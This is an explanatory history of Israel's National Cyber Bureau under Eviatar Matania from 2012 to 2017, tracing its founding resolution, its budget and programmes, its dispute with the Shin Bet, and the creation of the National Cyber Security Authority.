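# Eviatar Matania and Israel's National Cyber Bureau, 2012–2017

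## Why Israel created a cyber bureau, and what Resolution 3611 let it do (2002–2011)

Eviatar Matania (born 1966) is an Israeli professor of security studies who headed the country's National Cyber Bureau from the start of 2012 to the end of 2017. The Bureau was a small office in the Prime Minister's Office that advised the government on cyber policy, including the defence of civilian computer networks. The government created it in August 2011 through Resolution 3611. By the time Matania left, the Bureau had been through a long dispute with the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, over who should defend civilian networks. The Bureau also worked alongside a separate, newer operational agency by then, and the government had decided to merge the two.

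Matania graduated from Talpiot, an elite Israeli programme that combines military service with a science degree. Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Eviatar Matania* lists a first degree in mathematics and physics, a master's thesis in game theory on the strategies of inspectors and the operators they check, and a doctorate on how people perceive discrimination and injustice. According to an older Tel Aviv University profile, *פרופ' אביתר מתניה*, he worked in defence research and development, intelligence analysis and operations research, and later in high-tech and venture capital.

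### The system of 2002

Israel began protecting some of its civilian computers years before it created the National Cyber Bureau. In 1997, according to the Bureau's web page, the government launched Tehila, a project to secure ministries' connections to the internet. It took a larger step on 11 December 2002, when the ministerial committee on national security passed Resolution 84/B, on responsibility for protecting the country's computerised systems.

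Under 84/B, a new steering committee led by the national security adviser handled policy, and a new unit inside the Shin Bet, the National Information Security Authority (Re'em in Hebrew), held professional authority. Tabansky (2013), in *Cyberdefense Policy of Israel*, lists eight duties for the unit, most of them steps in a single procedure. The unit assessed the threat and submitted its assessment to the committee for approval. It proposed which systems should count as critical, then set standards for the organisations that ran them and gave those organisations professional instruction, drawing on intelligence from various sources. The organisations themselves paid for everything from day-to-day protection to backup and recovery.

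Ministers gave this role to the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Tabansky argues that putting the army in charge of civilian organisations' computers would have raised a legal problem and, more importantly, an ethical one, whereas Israeli law already allowed the Shin Bet and the police to intervene in civilian matters for security purposes. The Shin Bet also had an information security unit, which looked after embassies and state-owned corporations, so ministers could expand that unit instead of creating a new one. An amendment to a 1998 law on security in public bodies then gave the unit its supervisory powers, which covered privately owned infrastructure despite the law's title.

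The list began with somewhat more than a dozen organisations. *National Cyber Security Organisation* (Housen-Couriel, 2017) lists ministries, courts, banks, hospitals, water and gas companies, internet providers, the railways and the stock exchange among the kinds of body regulated. On paper, the Shin Bet's unit could issue directives to listed organisations, inspect any data they held and impose sanctions on those that disobeyed, according to *The Cyber Defense Organizations Protecting Israel's Critical Infrastructure and Related Challenges* (Shimazu, 2022).

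Enforcement appears to have been weaker in practice. In *היבטים בהיערכות המדינה להגנת המרחב הקיברנטי*, a 2016 audit of the country's preparedness in cyberspace, the State Comptroller of Israel found that several listed organisations were behind schedule in meeting the Shin Bet's security requirements, including some that the service had guided for a relatively long time. The auditors recommended that officials look for ways to enforce the instructions and consider writing them into law, which suggests that the existing sanctions had not worked. They also found that, up to December 2014, the heads of the steering committee had not given ministers the reports on the state of protection that the 2002 decision required.

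Small and medium-sized businesses, non-governmental organisations and the general public were not on the list. Shimazu writes that they had no state protection through the first decade of the century, while the threats to them grew.

### The National Cyber Initiative

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu first asked the National Security Council, which advises the government on foreign affairs and defence, to review cyber policy, but Tabansky reports that it apparently did not do so. Netanyahu then turned to Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired major general and professor who chaired the National Council for Research and Development in the Ministry of Science and Technology. Tabansky writes that Ben-Israel accepted the job in August 2010. Ben-Israel dates his team's appointment to 17 November 2010 in his covering letter to its report, which the ministry issued as *המיזם הקיברנטי הלאומי* (2011). Both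 dates may be right if an informal request came first.

More than 80 people in eight subcommittees worked on the National Cyber Initiative for about half a year. The main committee included the director-general of the finance ministry, the commander of Unit 8200 in army intelligence, and Erez Kreiner, who ran the Shin Bet's unit. Netanyahu wanted Israel to be among the world's five leading cyber powers by 2015. Defence was only part of the brief, and the subcommittees spent much of their effort on supercomputing, encryption, university research and the growth of an Israeli cyber industry.

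The experts found that existing bodies protected the security establishment and critical systems, and that the main gap in defence was in civilian cyberspace as a whole. Their list of possible targets included electricity, water, food supply, municipal services, small businesses and mobile phones. They wrote that Israel had no national direction in cyber defence and no national body with powers in the civilian sector.

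The experts made two organisational proposals in response. Recommendation 1a called for a national cyber headquarters, which would replace the 2002 steering committee, make policy, raise public awareness and start developing defensive tools. The agencies already protecting computer systems would keep their duties. The subcommittee on critical systems saw no need to change how responsibility for those systems was divided, and Kreiner's seat on the main committee may have influenced that view. Recommendation 1b concerned everyone the existing agencies did not protect. It called for either an executive body to handle the security of the civilian sector or wider powers for an existing body, and gave the Shin Bet's unit as an example. The experts had thus set out both sides of the later dispute in May 2011 without choosing between them.

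The team was more definite about equipment. A national "defence shell" would include a system to detect attacks early, a CERT (an emergency response centre for computer attacks), and a control centre inside the new headquarters. Because the shell would involve monitoring, the team wanted supervision to protect people's privacy.

### What the government adopted

The government passed Resolution 3611 on 7 August 2011, three months after Ben-Israel signed his letter. Tabansky and Housen-Couriel both write that it adopted the Initiative's recommendations, and it did adopt many of them, but it left out recommendation 1b. The Government of Israel's *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (2011) set up a headquarters but did not create an executive body for the civilian sector or widen the powers of the Shin Bet's unit. Ministers left the matter for the new office to work out.

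The Bureau's mission was to act as "an advising body for the Prime Minister, the government and its committees", recommending national policy and promoting its implementation. Nineteen tasks followed:

- **Policy and law:** advise ministers, prepare their discussions, follow up their decisions, and promote legislation and regulation.
- **Assessment:** define once a year the national threat that defenders should prepare for, and assemble both an intelligence picture and a picture of the state of the country's defences.
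- **Preparedness:** draw up a concept for emergencies, run exercises, and publish warnings and advice for the public.
- **Research, industry and education:** promote cyber and supercomputing research, encourage Israeli companies and advance national education plans.
- **Coordination:** bring together ministries, the defence community, universities and business, and work with counterparts abroad.

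The remaining tasks were to settle certain questions of responsibility as a "regulating body", and to do anything else in the field that the prime minister lawfully assigned. The 19 tasks covered a wide range but gave the Bureau little power. None authorised it to enter a company's network during an attack or order a company to fix anything. It could warn the public about a threat and recommend that someone be given the power to act on it.

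The Bureau also started with modest means. Ministers capped the 2011 budget for setting it up and running it at NIS 4.5 million, which covered less than five months. The initial staff would fill three posts in the Prime Minister's Office. Writing in January 2013, Tabansky put the Bureau's later budget at about NIS 500 million a year for five years. The Head had 90 days from his appointment to submit a work plan, which had to follow principles that Ben-Israel had outlined. The plan's eight items included the defence shell, domestic cyber technologies and better oversight of exports.

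The Head reported directly to the prime minister, who was to re-examine this arrangement within two years. The post carried the salary of a ministry's director-general and a three-year term, which could be extended once for another three years. The government also encouraged a one-time waiver of the usual public tender so that Netanyahu could choose the Head himself.

The exception to the Bureau's direct access was foreign affairs and security, where its advice and its preparation of ministers' discussions had to go through the National Security Council. Tabansky summarises this as an exclusion of security and foreign relations from the Bureau's remit, which slightly overstates the restriction, since the Bureau could still advise on them through the Council. Much of the Bureau's work could count as "security", because its main subject was attacks on the state's computers.

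The resolution did not apply to what the government called the special bodies: the army, the police, the Shin Bet, the foreign intelligence service Mossad and the defence establishment, a category that included some defence suppliers. They would instead agree special arrangements with the Bureau within 120 days of its establishment. This made it harder for the Bureau to assemble intelligence "from all parties in the intelligence community", as it was tasked to do, because it needed information from agencies that the resolution did not bind. Ministers also stated that the resolution did not detract from powers that other bodies already held. Those included the Shin Bet's powers over critical systems.

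### How the "regulating body" clause worked

The Bureau's one power beyond making recommendations was to act as a regulating body, deciding which agency was responsible for a given subject, how far that responsibility reached and how the agencies involved should relate to one another. It could do this only where clearly nobody was responsible, or where so many bodies were active that coordination had failed.

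For example, if nobody were responsible for the networks of private clinics, the Bureau could publish a decision assigning them to the health ministry. If no one objected, the decision would take effect within 30 days, unless the Bureau had set a later date. The head of the ministry could object in writing to the prime minister, the minister in charge and the Bureau. The prime minister would then have 120 days to rule on the dispute or bring it before the government or the ministerial committee on national security. Until there was a ruling, only the undisputed parts of the decision would have force.

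An objector could therefore stop the Bureau, at least for a while, without winning the argument. The text contains no fallback if the prime minister lets the 120 days pass, so delay favoured the objector. An agency could also dispute the Bureau's right to decide at all, by insisting that the agency was already responsible for the field and that there was no gap to fill.

One argument for this design is that some agencies had statutory powers, and it would have been strange for a new advisory office to redistribute their work on its own authority. The clause also let the Bureau force a neglected question before the prime minister, which was of some use when no agency took responsibility for the problem. But it was of little use against the Shin Bet. The service was clearly responsible for the listed critical systems, so the conditions for using the clause were hard to meet there. They were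 easier to meet for companies outside the list, but the Shin Bet was a special body, and the text leaves unclear whether a Bureau decision could bind it.

### The appointment and the 120 days

Accounts differ on when Matania took over. Israel Defense's *Head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate to Step Down* says Netanyahu appointed him in 2011, while the speaker's biography in RSA Conference's *Eviatar Matania* says he had been Head since the Bureau's establishment in 2012. Both dates fit the older Tel Aviv University profile, which says Netanyahu appointed him in late 2011 and the Bureau began operating on 1 January 2012. The State Comptroller of Israel also dates the Bureau's creation to the start of 2012. When Matania left, Netanyahu thanked him for six years as Head, the longest term Resolution 3611 allowed, in a statement that the Embassy of Israel published as *PM Netanyahu to appoint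 new head of the national cybersecurity agency* (2017).

The government had asked for a specialist with experience in cyber matters. Neither of Matania's university profiles lists an earlier post in network defence, but he may have held one, since public pages rarely give full careers in Israeli defence research. From 2009 to 2011 he was a research fellow at Tel Aviv University's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, which helped write the Initiative's report. He was not on the Initiative's main committee, and neither profile lists any role in the Initiative.

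Several deadlines ran from the day the Bureau began work. Within 120 days, the Head had to submit a comprehensive concept for defending cyberspace, coordinated with the special bodies, to replace the one in Resolution 84/B. In the same period the Bureau had to agree working procedures with the National Security Council, the foreign ministry and the Shin Bet's unit. Agreeing them with the Shin Bet's unit was delicate, because the service had the most to lose from the new order for civilian defence that Matania was to propose. His concept had to include an updated definition of what the unit did in the civilian field, and under the resolution that update would rest on the recommendation of the head of the Shin Bet.

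The 120 days, counted from 1 January 2012, ended on 30 April. The State Comptroller found that the Bureau missed the deadline. Ministers did not settle the question of responsibility until February 2015. Their decision, the Government of Israel's *Advancing the National Preparedness for Cyber Security* (2015), opens by citing the article that had set the deadline.

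## Building the Bureau and the dispute with the Shin Bet (2012–2014)

About a month after Matania's appointment, The Jewish Chronicle reported in *Web wars break out in cyberspace* that he had not begun hiring and that the government had not allocated any money. A government technology expert told the newspaper that four agencies already dealt with cyber defence and that the new body was only complicating matters.

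Over the next three years the Bureau funded research, education and industry programmes. This went fairly smoothly, probably because ministries and universities had good reason to welcome the money. The Bureau also tried to settle who should defend the civilian networks that no agency protected, which led to a dispute with the Shin Bet.

### Research, schools and companies

The Bureau could not order other bodies to do much, but it could offer to share their costs. Matania told Opall-Rome of *Defense News* in 2016 that the Bureau had matching budgets with the Chief Scientist, who funded industrial research, and with the ministries of economy, science and education. Under such an arrangement, a ministry adds its own money to the Bureau's, which gives the Bureau some say over spending it does not control. Matania put his budget in the "hundreds of millions of shekels" and gave no sums for individual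 programmes.

Some of the money went to universities. Housen-Couriel writes that the Bureau agreed with several of them to set up cyber research centres, beginning with an interdisciplinary centre at Tel Aviv University in 2014. In Tel Aviv University's *How did Israel become a global cyber-power?*, Matania later counted six such centres.

The Bureau also supported school programmes together with the education ministry and the army. Magshimim and Nitzanei Magshimim are after-school courses for pupils from poorer or more remote parts of Israel. Gvahim prepares pupils for a school-leaving exam in cyber security, mathematics and computer science. The army had an interest in them because many of the pupils would soon be conscripts.

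The Chief Scientist offered companies research grants and backed start-up incubators, in some cases with the Bureau's help. The Bureau also worked with the defence ministry's research directorate on Masad, a programme for technology with both civilian and military uses.

The best-known project was CyberSpark, a hub in the southern city of Beersheba meant to put researchers, companies and government defenders close together. The Bureau founded it in 2014 with the city, Ben-Gurion University and companies including IBM, Deutsche Telekom, Lockheed Martin and the data-storage firm EMC. Some early commitments were small. iHLS's *Executive Cyber Intelligence Bi-Weekly Report by INSS-CSFI* (2014) put the initial investment by Lockheed Martin and EMC in a research centre there at $1 million.

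Tabansky and Ben Israel (2015), in *The National Cyber-Strategy of Israel and the INCB*, list a marked increase in cyber education and research among the Bureau's successes. They knew the subject well but were hardly neutral, because both belonged to Tel Aviv University's cyber centre and Ben Israel had designed the Bureau.

Progress was slower where the Bureau had to regulate. The State Comptroller found that the Bureau surveyed foreign security standards well behind schedule. By the end of the audit in 2015, the Bureau had not worked out how to grade firms that sell services such as penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a client's network with permission. In August 2012 it had recommended that the ministries regulating each sector also promote that sector's cyber defence, but three years later some of them were still not involved. A public committee did study the cyber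 professions in 2014, and at the end of 2015 the Bureau published a plan to regulate five of them by 2021.

### What the Bureau's figures measured

When Opall-Rome asked for data to support Netanyahu's view that Israel was a top cyber power, Matania said that Israel had exported about $4 billion of cyber products and services in 2015, which he believed was second only to the United States and more than all of Europe combined. He also said that Israel had attracted some 10% of the world's private investment in cyber in 2014 and close to 20% in 2015, though it had about 0.1% of the world's population. According to another Bureau figure, cited by Housen-Couriel, Israel had about 8% of the global cybersecurity market in 2014.

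All of these figures came from an office whose job included promoting the industry. Even if they are right, they do not show how much of the growth the Bureau caused. Israel already had a technology industry and army units that trained people for it, so some of the growth would surely have happened anyway.

Export and investment figures are an even weaker measure of how well Israel was defended. Exports protect customers abroad, and investors back a company because they expect it to sell. An Israeli food producer could have had terrible security while an Israeli start-up sold excellent protection to its foreign competitors. To judge the country's defences, officials would have needed to know which organisations needed protection, how many of them met a reasonable standard and how quickly they recovered from attacks.

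The State Comptroller found that the Bureau had not finished mapping Israel's civilian cyberspace and had set neither a work plan nor a timetable for doing so. The auditors recommended that reports to the government include quantitative measures of results, so that ministers could judge the state of cyber defence for themselves. They acknowledged that the Bureau's creation had broadened and deepened the government's work on cyber, but found that the state's response was not keeping up with the threat outside critical infrastructure and a few other sectors.

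iHLS's *Israel: Doubts Concerning the Performance of the National Cyber Bureau* was harsher, citing an unnamed senior source who claimed that many systems meant to be cut off from other networks were still connected and exposed. The source also said that officials took credit for the attacks they caught and were unaware of smaller ones. The Prime Minister's Office declined to comment. A single anonymous critic is weak evidence, but the audit gives some reason to take the complaint seriously.

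### An office under the prime minister

Matania agreed with Opall-Rome that cost-sharing between ministries would have been hard to arrange from outside the Prime Minister's Office. He also argued that a cyber authority under an interior ministry concentrates on crime and regulation, while under a national security body "use of force tends to prevail". An office under the prime minister, he said, could cover everything from cybercrime to cyberwarfare and also look after the economic benefits. He said experience around the world supported this, but he did not name any countries.

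Opall-Rome gave her own example, a dispute between ministries over export licences for cyber products. She wrote that Matania's direct access to Netanyahu was useful in such disputes, and that the new licensing policy heavily favoured industry. The example supports the claim that access to the prime minister brings influence. It less clearly shows balance, because the Bureau had a duty to promote the industry that benefited.

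The main objection to this arrangement is that a prime minister can misuse an agency that answers to him alone. Chachko, in *Persistent Aggrandizement?* (2020), argues that Israel's system is "particularly susceptible to politicization" because the lead agency effectively reports directly to the prime minister. She was writing about the later Directorate and a draft law to give it powers over private networks. The draft let the prime minister add to the list of "vital" interests that justified the agency's intervention. Chachko warns that he could also end up deciding what counted as disinformation, a power that would tempt a politician facing an election.

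The objection is weaker against the Bureau of 2012, which had little power to misuse. It became more important as Matania asked for an operational agency alongside the Bureau. Giving the job to the Shin Bet would not have solved the problem, because, as Shimazu notes, the Shin Bet also reports directly to the prime minister. Chachko proposes stronger oversight inside the agency, in parliament and in the courts, which would be useful wherever the agency was placed.

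The Shin Bet's own access to the prime minister also limited what the Bureau could gain from its position. Matania could take a disagreement straight to Netanyahu, but so could the head of the Shin Bet. If Netanyahu did not want to choose between them, the dispute would remain unresolved.

### Who should protect Teva?

The fullest account of the dispute is Ravid's 2014 Haaretz article, *Israeli security agencies in turf battle over cyber war; Netanyahu to decide*. Five unnamed current and former senior officials, all closely involved, told him that the fight was full of mudslinging and politicking, and that prestige and large budgets were at stake.

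Around autumn 2013, officials tried to decide who should protect large private companies that were not on the list of critical infrastructure. Ravid names the drug maker Teva, the food company Osem and the airline El Al. A serious attack on Teva or Osem could badly hurt the economy, and the Shin Bet was protecting neither company. El Al is a doubtful example because Housen-Couriel includes it among the supervised organisations in 2017, although it may have joined the list after Ravid wrote.

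One possible answer was to add such companies to the list. The State Comptroller found two organisations, unnamed in the public summary, whose work was important enough to justify considering them, but officials had examined them rather late or not at all. A longer list might have helped Teva, but it could hardly have covered the hundreds of thousands of organisations the Bureau had in mind. It would also have involved the Shin Bet in more companies' computer systems, which the Bureau wanted to avoid.

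In its paper to Netanyahu, the Bureau proposed a new state security agency under its own authority. The agency would put up "virtual walls" around organisations that had no government protection, and the Shin Bet would stay out of civilian firms' systems.

Edward Snowden's leaks probably helped this argument. In June 2013 Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began leaking documents about mass surveillance by American and allied intelligence agencies. Tabansky (2020), in *Israel Defense Forces and National Cyber Defense*, treats the leaks as essential background to what Israel did next. A security service that enters a network to protect it may be tempted to use that access for its other work. Tabansky adds that the Shin Bet had never abused its access to critical infrastructure and that civilian oversight of the service was well developed. The Bureau's case therefore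 depended on whether companies would trust the service in future, not on any past misconduct.

A company that has just been hacked may need to show outsiders its logs, its customers' data and its embarrassing mistakes. It will probably trust an agency with these more readily if the agency has no interest in investigating its staff or customers. *Structuring Israel's Cyber Defense* (Even, Siman-Tov and Siboni, 2016) describes similar reasoning behind the agency that Israel eventually created: defending cyberspace requires close cooperation across the civilian sector, and therefore a civilian body that deals only with cyber security.

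The Shin Bet replied in its own paper that defensive barriers were not enough. It wanted to act against hackers while they were still organising and planning, as it did against terrorists. Sources in the service made the same argument in Israel Defense's *ISA in the Cyber Era* and spoke of using double agents online. The service already employed hundreds of computer specialists. It also had an agreement with the commercial banks to guide their preparations for attacks, which suggests that private businesses could work with it.

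This argument has considerable merit. An agency that only builds defences has to protect every organisation all the time, whereas one that learns of a plan in advance can warn the target or stop the attacker. A new civilian agency would have had no agents of its own and would have relied on the Shin Bet and other services for such warnings. If those services were slow to share what they knew, its defences would have been weaker.

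But the argument supports the Shin Bet pursuing hackers more strongly than it supports the service running a food company's defences. Early action works only against attackers the service has identified, and Matania later told Opall-Rome that defenders often do not know who is attacking them. Osem would need help with its network whether the intruder was an Iranian officer or a criminal after money. The two proposals were compatible in principle, since a civilian agency could help the victims while the Shin Bet went after the attackers. The two sides still disagreed about whether the agencies could share information quickly enough and who would get the budget.

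Privacy was an incomplete argument for the Bureau, because keeping the Shin Bet out of company computers removed one danger to privacy but the new agency would need limits too. In February 2015, as the government prepared to approve the agency, a group of lawyers and data-security experts wrote to the attorney general to oppose it. According to Al-Monitor's *How Israel balances cyber security, privacy*, they complained that the plan gave the agency many powers and included no civilian mechanism to supervise it.

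### Five papers and a decision

Netanyahu now had a paper from each side. In 2013 he asked his national security adviser, Yaakov Amidror, for a recommendation. Amidror, who was near the end of his term, supported the Bureau and advised Netanyahu to create the new agency, but Netanyahu did not decide.

Netanyahu then asked Amidror's successor, Yossi Cohen, a former deputy head of the Mossad. A few months later Cohen recommended the opposite, adopting in full the Shin Bet's position that the resources should go to the service and not to a new agency. Ravid reports the two advisers' conclusions but not their reasons, so it is hard to judge whether they disagreed about the threat, privacy or cost. Netanyahu again put off the decision.

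For the fifth paper, Netanyahu turned to Ben-Israel, who formed a team with representatives of all the institutions concerned. After a few months, the team sided with the Bureau. Ben-Israel was an odd choice to judge the dispute because, according to Ravid, he had drafted Resolution 3611, so Netanyahu was asking him whether to enlarge an institution he had designed. By early 2015, Ben-Israel also headed Tel Aviv University's cyber centre, which had been set up through an agreement with the Bureau.

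Still, the outcome may not have been certain from the start. Al-Monitor, which interviewed Ben-Israel, reports that he first supported the Shin Bet and changed his mind mainly to protect privacy and data security. That fits his 2011 report, which did not choose between the two options. The story comes at least partly from Ben-Israel, but he had little reason to invent an earlier preference for the side that lost.

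While Netanyahu hesitated, both organisations tried to strengthen their positions. The Bureau began setting up a national monitoring centre to work separately from the Shin Bet's cyber unit. The Shin Bet expanded its own cyber activities and spending, and told Netanyahu about its successes when he visited. The Bureau's centre may have been an early form of the national CERT. Tabansky says the CERT began work in Beersheba on 1 July 2014, during the dispute, but Chachko gives a later date and says it was running by 2017.

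Gabi Siboni, who directed a cyber warfare programme at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told Ravid that the lack of a decision on responsibility was causing friction and making the work less effective. The State Comptroller's findings support him. The auditors found no sign that the Bureau had coordinated with the Shin Bet, although both had been helping the ministries that regulated particular sectors. They also found that the long wait for a decision had held up new legislation and most of the organisational changes needed to extend protection to more of the civilian sector.

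The Prime Minister's Office had planned a discussion for late July 2014, but the war in Gaza delayed it until September. On 21 September Netanyahu told the cabinet that he had decided the previous week to create a national authority for cyber defence. In a position paper on the decision, Shay (2015) dates it to 14 September, the day Ravid's article appeared.

Netanyahu compared the new authority to an air force, describing it as a new kind of force to meet a new kind of threat. He said in the Israeli government's *New National Authority for Operative Cyber Defense* (2014) that Israel would defend its citizens as well as important facilities and security agencies, and would not rely on existing agencies to do so. Matania would lead the establishment of the authority, which would work alongside the Bureau. He called the decision "historic" and said it would help both defence and economic growth.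 Keinon wrote in *Gov't to establish upgraded cyber security authority* that the decision ended a year-long battle over a field expected to attract large budgets.

Matania had won the argument over who should defend companies like Teva, and Netanyahu gave him 60 days to bring a plan to the security cabinet. Counted from the September announcement, that period ended on 20 November, but the government did not approve the authority until February 2015. The State Comptroller found that the documents ministers received before the vote contained no alternative to the proposal, and that the Bureau had not set out the cost of the different options. Ministers therefore had no written version of the plan Cohen had recommended months earlier. The September announcement had left open what would happen to the Shin Bet's unit, which was still supervising critical infrastructure.

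## Separating policy from operational defence (2015–2016)

On 15 February 2015 the Government of Israel approved a new agency, the National Cyber Security Authority, in Resolution 2444. The Bureau had been open for just over three years, and the defence concept that Matania was due to give ministers within 120 days was nearly three years late. The Bureau kept responsibility for policy, while the Authority was given operational defence, which means detecting and containing attacks as they happen and helping the victims recover.

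### What the Authority was for

Ministers told the Authority to run "all the operational defensive efforts in cyberspace at the national level". It would handle incidents in real time, keep an up-to-date picture of the situation, analyse intelligence and work with the army and the security services. The government put the details of that cooperation in a secret addendum, so the public text probably leaves out much of what the Bureau and the Shin Bet had argued about.

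The Authority would also run the national CERT, which would serve the whole economy and not only the organisations on the Shin Bet's list. The CERT would help victims, share information about threats and act as the contact point between companies and the defence agencies. Housen-Couriel adds that foreign companies and other countries' CERTs could use it as their single point of contact in Israel.

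The Bureau had 90 days to agree the CERT's working principles with the attorney general and to propose limits on a planned early-warning system, which would collect information about attacks and might affect basic rights. Lawyers and security experts had complained that month about the lack of civilian supervision, and they now had a promise that rules would be written.

The Authority's other duties were to raise standards across the economy through training, exercises and licensing, and to write and apply a national cyber security doctrine. The published articles do not authorise the Authority to enter a company's network against the company's will. Ministers also wanted a cyber security law, and gave the Bureau and government lawyers six months to prepare a memorandum for one.

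### Matania's position above both units

The Authority and the Bureau became "two independent auxiliary units" of the Prime Minister's Office, under an umbrella body called the National Cyber Directorate. The Authority's head was fully responsible for its mission, including its operations and staff. Matania remained head of the Bureau and also became head of the Directorate, and the Authority's work plans required his approval.

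On a plain reading, the Authority's head could respond to an attack on a port without consulting Matania, but Matania had a say in whether the Authority would focus on ports or hospitals that year. Their relative rank was less clear. Even and colleagues describe the Authority's head as subordinate to Matania, although the resolution calls the units independent. A Knesset subcommittee soon doubted that the Prime Minister's Office needed both units.

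Ministers also planned an advisory committee of up to five people, chosen by the prime minister, to deal with fundamental policy on the Authority's work. After a build-up period from 2015 to 2017, the committee would recommend a long-term structure for the Directorate. Ministers therefore seem to have treated the two-unit arrangement as something of a trial.

### The tasks that left the Bureau

The clearest evidence of the split is Article 11, in which ministers annulled tasks 2(i) to 2(m) of the Bureau's 2011 task list. The English translation of Resolution 3611 numbers the tasks from 1 to 19, so these letters correspond to tasks 9 to 13. This match is reliable because task 18, the "regulating body" power, appears elsewhere in the same translation as Article 2(r), and r is the eighteenth letter.

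| Task annulled | What the Bureau had to do from 2011 | Closest task of the Authority in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2(i), or 9 | Run national and international exercises | Conduct exercises and training |
| 2(j), or 10 | Assemble an intelligence picture | Consolidate and analyse intelligence |
| 2(k), or 11 | Assemble a national situation picture | Maintain situational awareness |
| 2(l), or 12 | Raise public awareness of threats | No direct equivalent |
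| 2(m), or 13 | Publish warnings and advice for the public | Share information with organisations through the CERT |

Without these tasks, the Bureau was much closer to a pure policy office. The change may have slightly disadvantaged the general public. The Authority's published tasks refer to organisations and "the market" where the 2011 list referred to the public, though the Authority could still address ordinary people too.

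Ministers rewrote two more tasks, which slightly expanded the Bureau's role in research and education. Under task 2(f), or 6, the Bureau had promoted research through professional bodies, and it could now also advance research independently where national cyber security required it. Task 2(n), or 14, changed from a vague duty to advance education plans and the "wise use of cyberspace" to a duty to write a national strategy for human capital and promote projects to carry it out.

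The split left some overlap between the two units. Each year the Bureau still had to define the threat that the country should prepare for, but it no longer assembled the intelligence picture it would need to do so. The Authority was to write "doctrine" while the Bureau led "policy and strategy", and the resolution does not define the boundary between them. Matania oversaw both units, which probably made such overlaps easier to manage.

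### Regulation through existing ministries

On the same day, ministers adopted a regulatory policy that the Bureau had written, set out in Resolution 2443, *Advancing National Regulation and Governmental Leadership in Cyber Security* (Government of Israel, 2015). The government did not want to add regulators, so each ministry that already regulated a sector would set up a unit to guide that sector on cyber security. In Housen-Couriel's example, the transport ministry would guide the transport sector. If several ministries regulated the same sector, the head of the Bureau would decide which of them took the lead.

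This arrangement has advantages, since a health ministry already knows its hospitals and the hospitals do not have to deal with another inspector. But it depends on ministries that may have little expertise or interest in computer security. Some had not taken part after the Bureau made a similar recommendation in 2012, but now they at least had a government decision to carry out and were due to get a specialist agency to consult.

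A unit inside the Authority would regulate the people and companies that sold cyber security. Ministers also wanted government offices to set an example. Each office had to spend at least 8% of its IT budget on cyber security, or 6% if it could justify an exception, and bring its headquarters up to the ISO 27001 security standard within two years. A new unit called Yahav, with only four posts and NIS 1.5 million for 2015, would guide them. Yahav took professional instruction from the Authority but worked under the director of the government's IT unit.

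### Carmeli opens the Authority

In January 2016 the cabinet appointed Buky Carmeli to head the Authority. The Jewish Press (2016) reported that he had spent more than 20 years in Unit 8200 and the security establishment, and had most recently run a cyber defence technology unit in the defence ministry. The Bureau had promoted the Authority as a civilian alternative to the Shin Bet, and a career security official would now lead it. His background weakens the Bureau's argument only slightly, because companies had more reason to worry about an agency's duties than about its director's past employers.

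The Authority officially began work in April 2016. In July, Matania told Opall-Rome that his organisation had dozens of people and would have hundreds. Netanyahu had instructed Matania in 2014 to lead the Authority's establishment, but later thanked Carmeli for creating it "out of nothing", according to the Embassy of Israel. It seems fair to credit Matania with the design and the political work, and Carmeli with much of the hiring and the start of operations.

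### Taking critical infrastructure from the Shin Bet

In Resolution 2444, ministers had also decided that the Authority would take over protection of critical infrastructure from the Shin Bet within three years of being established. The Bureau had six months to give the prime minister an outline. The agreement with the Shin Bet took longer. Even and colleagues date the memorandum of understanding to 9 June 2016, almost 16 months after the resolution. They expected the tension between the two agencies to persist.

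The Shin Bet's supervisory powers came from a statute, so the Knesset had to change the law. Matania and Carmeli defended the government's bill before the Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee on 20 July. *פרוטוקול מס' 104 מישיבת ועדת החוץ והביטחון* (2016) records their exchanges with its members. The committee's chairman, Avi Dichter, was a former head of the Shin Bet.

Matania called the service's standard of guidance among the best in the world. He argued for moving the work because, in his view, attacks on many smaller systems, none of them critical alone, could seriously damage the country. An essential process might also run through several organisations, only some of which were on the list. He argued that the state could not protect the critical systems well in isolation, because they connected to so many others, and could not protect everyone else without them.

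Anat Berko, a member of the governing Likud party, asked whether such a new agency could take on so much. Carmeli said it could, because the Shin Bet would lend staff, the handover would take place in two stages, and he could delay parts of it if necessary. He added that for each official giving instructions, a supervised organisation typically had five to ten people doing the work, and those people would stay where they were.

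The bill let the prime minister name the Authority's head as the "authorised officer" who instructs the listed organisations. Without that order, the Shin Bet would keep the job. The steering committee from 2002, which Matania chaired as head of the Bureau, would continue to recommend which organisations belonged on the list and to check that the supervisor was doing its work properly. Matania said this independent committee existed partly to prevent conflicts of interest. But the transfer created a new conflict, because he would be checking an agency that he also helped to direct. He approved the Authority's work plans, whereas he had no responsibility for the Shin Bet's.

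The longest argument was about classified information, which some of the listed organisations held and for which the Shin Bet was responsible by law. Under the June agreement, the Authority would use its own judgement for material up to the lowest grade of classification and follow the Shin Bet's rules for anything secret or above. Miri Frenkel-Shor, the committee's legal adviser, objected that the Shin Bet law made no such distinction, and suggested that the service could keep this part of the work. Amit Ashkenazi, the Directorate's legal adviser, replied that an organisation should not have two supervisors for the same subject.

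Dichter then asked who would be responsible if an organisation followed its instructions and still had a breach. The two sides had reached their agreement six weeks earlier, but they gave different answers. The Shin Bet's representative eventually said that the head of the Shin Bet would be responsible, even for the lowest grade. Matania said that the Authority's head would be responsible up to that grade and the head of the Shin Bet above it.

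Members also worried about the Authority's legal status. It existed only by government decision, and the bill would assign it work without establishing it in statute. Frenkel-Shor said she would have preferred a more orderly arrangement but saw no legal obstacle. The committee favoured a temporary law, but Carmeli opposed this because he needed to offer senior people from industry some stability. He compared a temporary law to persuading a foreign expert to move to Israel and then making him renew his visa every year.

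Carmeli lost that argument. The Knesset passed the law on 3 August by 48 votes to 8, according to TPS-IL's *Cyber Defense Competence Transferred from Security Agencies to National Cyber Authority* (2016), and it was due to expire at the end of 2018. The Government of Israel's *תזכיר חוק להסדרת הביטחון בגופים ציבוריים (תיקון מס' 9) (מערך הסייבר הלאומי)* (2018), a memorandum on making the arrangement permanent, dates the handover to 2017. It also describes a division of classified information that matches the June agreement. An amendment dated 27 December 2018, four days before the deadline, removed the words "temporary provision" from the law's title, according to the Knesset's *ספר החוקים 2766* (2018).

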